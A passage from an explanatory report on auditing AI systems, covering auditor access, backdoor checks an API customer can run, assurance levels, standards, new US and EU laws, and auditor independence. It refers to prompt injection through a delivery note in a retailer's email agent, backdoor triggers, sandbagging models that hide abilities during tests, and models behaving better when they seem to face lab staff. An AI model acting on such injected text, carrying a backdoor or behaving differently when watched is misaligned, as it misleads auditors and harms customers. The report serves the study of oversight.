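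Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection, which a developer can combine. The first is a controlled interface. The auditor sends a test program to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the results, so the weights never leave those servers. Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult, because some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and the developer then runs them on the real one. The protected hardware described earlier could also keep the weights secret from the auditor and the tests secret from the developer.

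The second is a supervised facility, where auditors work on the developer's premises and machines. Nuclear inspectors already work on site. The third is a contract with penalties for leaks and rules on conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Charnock and colleagues add temporary accounts that expire and a record of everything the auditor opens.

Some developers have promised to go further and host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for longer periods. These evaluators may face a tradeoff like the one in the METR investigation described earlier, where researchers had close access to the agents' records but were limited in what they could publish.

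Both papers conclude that safeguards can make the risks manageable. Their arguments draw mostly on other industries, and neither paper tests the arrangements on a leading AI model. Casper co-wrote both, so the second isn't fully independent support for the first.

In practice, access is still limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders can often only query a model, at the developer's discretion, though government institutes have had some deeper access, as have METR and Apollo Research in pilots. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators also had little time, with less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The auditors in the sandbagging game had 240 person-hours for five models. They had access to the models' activations and were later allowed to train the models, but they still got most of them wrong.

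### What an API customer can still check

A retailer that rents its model can't run Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model's files. Renting from a well-known developer makes a stranger's backdoor less likely but doesn't exclude one. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough even for large models, and an attacker can put such examples on the public web. The retailer's auditor can still do several useful things:

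- search the tool calls, as well as the replies, for the planted customer details described earlier;
- have the model write customer emails, if the interface allows it, and try any strange phrases that recur;
- compare output probabilities with and without a suspicious phrase, where the provider supplies them;
- run the change monitors described earlier;
- ask the provider who has inspected this version, with what access and for how long, and whether anybody has scanned it for backdoors.

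The retailer also controls the systems around the model. If the agent doesn't need subject lines, the retailer can stop it from reading them, which would block "amber turnstile" there but not in the body of an email. Limits on the database account work wherever the trigger appears.

### Properties that no inspection can certify

| What the retailer would like to know | Closest available evidence | Why it isn't proof |
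|---|---|---|
| The model has no backdoor | A clean scan | Scanners miss some fixed phrases, and a trigger may be a topic, a speaker or a later round of training |
| A backdoor that somebody found is gone | Retraining, followed by new tests | Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem |
| The model has no other hidden behaviour | A search by people or an AI investigator | The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in 58% of searches, on faults known to exist |
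| The model isn't hiding abilities during tests | Further training on correct examples | The training also improved some harmless models |

The auditor can still make a narrower statement, for example that a scan of this model file found no fixed trigger phrases, and that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoors of this type in its published test. The auditor should report the scanner's version and the file's hash, along with what the agent could do if the scan missed a backdoor. The auditor can find this out with the crafted tool calls described earlier.

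## Who audits, against which standards, and what the law requires

By this stage the auditor of the email agent may have three successful delivery notes in 400 attempts, a clean backdoor scan and a log that leaves out the text Dana approved. These findings are little help to a supplier deciding whether to connect its own systems to the agent. Whether three successes in 400 is acceptable depends on what the retailer promised.

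The auditor therefore bases the opinion on criteria agreed at the start of the audit. If the two sides waited until after the tests, the retailer could claim that the failure rate found, such as 0.75%, had been the target. The supplier also needs reason to trust that the auditor is competent enough to find flaws and independent enough to report them. A usable opinion might state that the agent met 11 of its 12 criteria over four weeks, that it failed the one on payment details in 3 of 400 attempts, that the auditor never had access to the model's weights, and that the opinion lapses if the retailer changes the model.

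### Four levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, so that readers know how far to rely on an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with 48 authors, proposes a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The scale is meant for frontier developers, the companies whose models are at most a year behind the best. The dates in the last column are the paper's forecasts.

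| Level | Length and rough cost | Main evidence | What it can catch | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, policies that staff don't follow | Early to mid-2026 |
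| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, continuous monitoring, major decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception by a company with plenty of money | Possibly late 2027 |

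The levels differ mostly in how much the auditor trusts what the company says. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get, but still assumes that nobody is lying. An AAL-3 audit should expose most lies, but not those of a company that has tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

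The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible today. The 2027 dates depend on large investments beginning soon, and the cost figures are loose estimates.

The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, and some of the work done this autumn fell short even of AAL-1. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary list of minimum working conditions, which says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio cut back its plans and got four days. AAL-1 assumes a few weeks for an audit, though a biology test is only one part of one. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research,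 which studies what AI systems can do, said outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

More time doesn't help if the auditor examines the wrong thing. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is correct about the part examined and wrong about the risk as a whole. The retailer could run into all four of the paper's examples:

- The auditor tests the email agent, while an internal warehouse assistant that nobody mentioned has much wider permissions.
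- The agent passes, and a week later somebody connects a new tool.
- The mail filter and the model each pass their own tests, but the filter trusts delivery notes because it expects the model to be careful with them.
- The customer-facing service is well protected, and the folder with the training data is not. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen from them.

The paper's remedy is to audit the whole company. A retailer with one agent doesn't need this, as long as the report states what the auditor left out. Two of the paper's other proposals suit the retailer better. An auditor's opinion should lapse automatically when its assumptions fail, and an auditor who is refused access without a good reason should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

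### What the standards examine

An auditor who needs criteria can take them from a published standard, but the standards for AI examine quite different things.

| Standard | What the assessor examines | What a pass would tell the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews | Somebody at the retailer is in charge of the agent's risks and reviews them |
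| ISO/IEC 42006 | The bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | The certifier knows how to audit a management system for AI |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security requirements for an AI system, from design to disposal | The retailer has limited the agent's permissions, tested it and monitors it |
| NIST's risk framework and security controls | Whatever the organisation selects from them | It depends on the selection, and NIST issues no certificate |
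| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | A company's security controls, plus technical tests of its agents | Somebody has recently tested the agent itself |

ISO and IEC are international standards bodies, and ETSI is a European one. Suppose the retailer applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It writes an AI policy and puts a manager in charge of the agent. The manager's risk assessment rates prompt injection as a "medium" risk and gives the treatment as a line in the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in emails and attachments. The certifier reads the assessment, confirms that the line is in the prompt, interviews the manager and looks at the minutes of the last review. The certifier finds everything in order and issues the certificate, although the prompt injection in the dishonest seller's delivery note works as well as it did before.

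Nobody cheated here, though a demanding certifier might have asked how the manager knew that the treatment worked, since the standard calls for organisations to evaluate their own measures. But the standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and the certifier doesn't have to send any hostile notes to test the system. The certificate still has some value, because a certified retailer should at least know who is responsible for dealing with the fraud when somebody reports it.

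ETSI's requirements come closer to addressing the flaw. They include threat assessment, security testing, and a rule that an AI system should get only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. An auditor could use that rule to fail the database account that reads every customer's row. The delivery-note fraud needs no excess permission, so only security testing would reveal it, and the organisation decides how thoroughly to test. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate selections for single agents and for groups of agents. These selections would give auditors more specific things to check.

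The last row of the table is the only one that includes repeated technical tests of the agent. SOC 2 is a long-established examination in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls. The American accountants' association, the AICPA, now offers it together with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that involves retesting every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the combination a promising step. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in companies buying more of it. Retesting every three months would be better than reading meeting minutes, but the email agent's prompts and documents may change every week.

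### What the law requires

All of these standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law requires them. Few laws yet require an outside audit of AI, and none of the following would require one for the retailer's email agent.

| Rule | Who undergoes the audit | Who carries it out | Against what | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually the provider itself; an outside body for certain biometric systems and regulated products | The Act's requirements, including logging and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
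| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A third party without a financial interest | The Act and the developer's own published framework | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody has to | Auditors designated by the state | Methods that the auditor proposes | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | It regulates auditors, not developers | Auditors on a state register | Minimum standards for audits under state law | Signed 9 September 2026 |
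| White House accord | Six companies that volunteered | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | The company's own controls | Signed 29 September 2026 |

The EU's AI Act attaches most of its security duties to a list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Providers of such systems must build in automatic logging, protect the system against attacks such as poisoned data and inputs designed to fool the model, and keep monitoring it after the sale. Answering questions about parcels isn't on the list, so the retailer mainly has to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. If it used the same software to sort job applications, the high-risk duties would apply, but an amending law in force since 27 July has postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date in the table is for listed uses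 like recruitment, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. NPR reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators for large model developers but doesn't require them.

Illinois has gone further than any other American state. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, and Illinois added an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year.

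Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, including how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and then follow it. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide how strict to be, so a company that promises less will find the audit easier to pass. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for AI.

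The Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The report must describe any material deviations, the methods used, and the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. A developer that fails to get an audit can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but only the attorney general can bring a case. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of such a developer's revenue, and about what *Frontier AI Auditing* expects a single AAL-2 audit to cost.

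The Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The leak of one customer's phone number falls far below that threshold. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal caused no harm on that scale either, although an auditor might well ask whether the developer's framework addressed the behaviour that led to them.

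California's main new law on AI audits sets up a process for designating auditors but does not require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or running an AI system, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Local television nonetheless reported the signing under the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, but it doesn't have to designate any by then. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether they have the expertise. The agency must also set up working groups to advise on standards, with members including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

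A company might still want one of these audits because the law makes it relevant, though not decisive, if somebody sues over harm from the system. This gives companies a reason to hire an auditor, but not necessarily to choose a strict one.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the companion bill became law the same day. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the bill's April 2025 version, which proposed a state enrollment scheme for AI auditors, with minimum standards for any audit that state law requires. By the time the bill was signed, its title referred to "registration" instead of "enrollment".

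The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. First, the company controls and monitors its models, including making sure they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports from both checks and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

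This structure is sensible, and a retailer could copy it on a smaller scale for its own agent. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and Desai points out that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One signatory could bring in a hostile expert for six months and another a friendly consultant for a week, and both would have complied with the accord. The companies have said they will meet regularly to work out standards.

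### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific offer. In an essay of 12 September, he urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to verify the slowdown. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

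Within days Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have employee-like access. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, so a bad report could hurt sales of a product it helps promote. NPR found no mention of this other work in either company's press release. Anthropic didn't answer NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. The news agency ANI reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, but NPR says only that he is interested in a similar arrangement.

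Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, finds the plan naive. He argues that auditors who get a badge and a desk and join the Friday drinks will struggle to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Yet Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none, and auditors who talk to staff every day are unlikely to stay detached from them. Replacing the audit team after a fixed term would partly address this.

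Working from inside the company may also affect how the model behaves during an audit. In August the research group Transluce reported that models behaved differently depending on who they seemed to be talking to, even when the task was the same, and tended to answer employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who logs in with a company account might see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this no longer happens with newer models.

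### Paid by the company under audit

Both state laws let the audited company pay its auditor but forbid making the fee depend on the result, which removes the most obvious incentive for a favorable finding. A developer can still replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes the following year, and the Illinois Act has no rule against doing so. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contracts to prevent developers from switching auditors to get better results, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and, from AAL-3 upwards, payment from a source other than the audited company. By these criteria, neither law provides the independence that a high-assurance audit would need.

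The Illinois Act also bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't define "financial interest". The ban would presumably exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer. It is much less clear whether it would exclude a consulting firm in Accenture's position, and somebody will have to settle this before 2028.

Refusing money doesn't make an auditor fully independent either. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but discloses that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a building with some laboratory staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. OpenAI provided the $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation for free, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California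 is deciding who may verify AI*, and the credits paid for a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR deserves praise for publishing its ties, and they don't show that it softened any finding, but an investigator that needs its subject's help to pay for an investigation has little leverage.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms, and that only a legal mandate would change this. NPR adds that no such laws exist. The Illinois Act is a partial exception because it will require developers to admit an auditor, but only to check compliance, not necessarily to test the models.

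Auditors without ties to the companies are hard to find because the field is so small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, estimates that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, whose background is in nuclear safety, thinks that anyone with enough expertise has probably come into contact with the companies during their career. Chiodo wants an audit team to have a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would make the shortage worse. Desai adds that engineers who can attack a model and accountants who can assess a company's controls have different skills and aren't automatically qualified to do each other's work.

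Most of the people who argue for more auditing would benefit from it in some way. Fathom campaigned for laws on independent verification organisations, and one of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with employees of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, and two people from the AI Underwriting Company, the firm behind AIUC-1. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an AI verification institute. Such recommendations can enlarge the market for the authors' own services, as Gekker and colleagues openly stated about Irregular. Developers have the opposite interest because they want audits to be cheap, quick and lenient. Few outsiders know enough to judge the matter and have no stake in it.

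The paper argues that even a weak audit, at AAL-1, provides more than a company's assessment of itself. It concedes that such work wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields, and lists the danger of a "checkbox exercise" among its most urgent problems. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another co-author, told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has. Critics can answer that a thin report may do harm, because customers will read "independently audited" and stop asking questions.

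SecureBio had four days for its audit, which supports the case for starting early. The public knows this only because SecureBio had adopted a standard that made it disclose its working conditions. A developer can now expect a reporter to ask why it allowed four days when the standard suggests 20. Similarly, after METR complained about missing transcripts, OpenAI handed over a fuller set. Both auditors improved their position by publishing what had been wrong with their audits. The retailer's ISO certificate, by contrast, will probably be displayed in the lobby without its scope statement, so people who see it won't learn the audit's limits.

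*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American accounting firms and can punish them. California's scheme makes a modest start by requiring the state agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, procedures for suspending or removing a verification organisation, for instance over a conflict of interest, a misleading report or a lapse in its own cybersecurity. The Illinois audit duty begins on the same day, so developers there may have to choose their first auditors before any state has removed a bad one.
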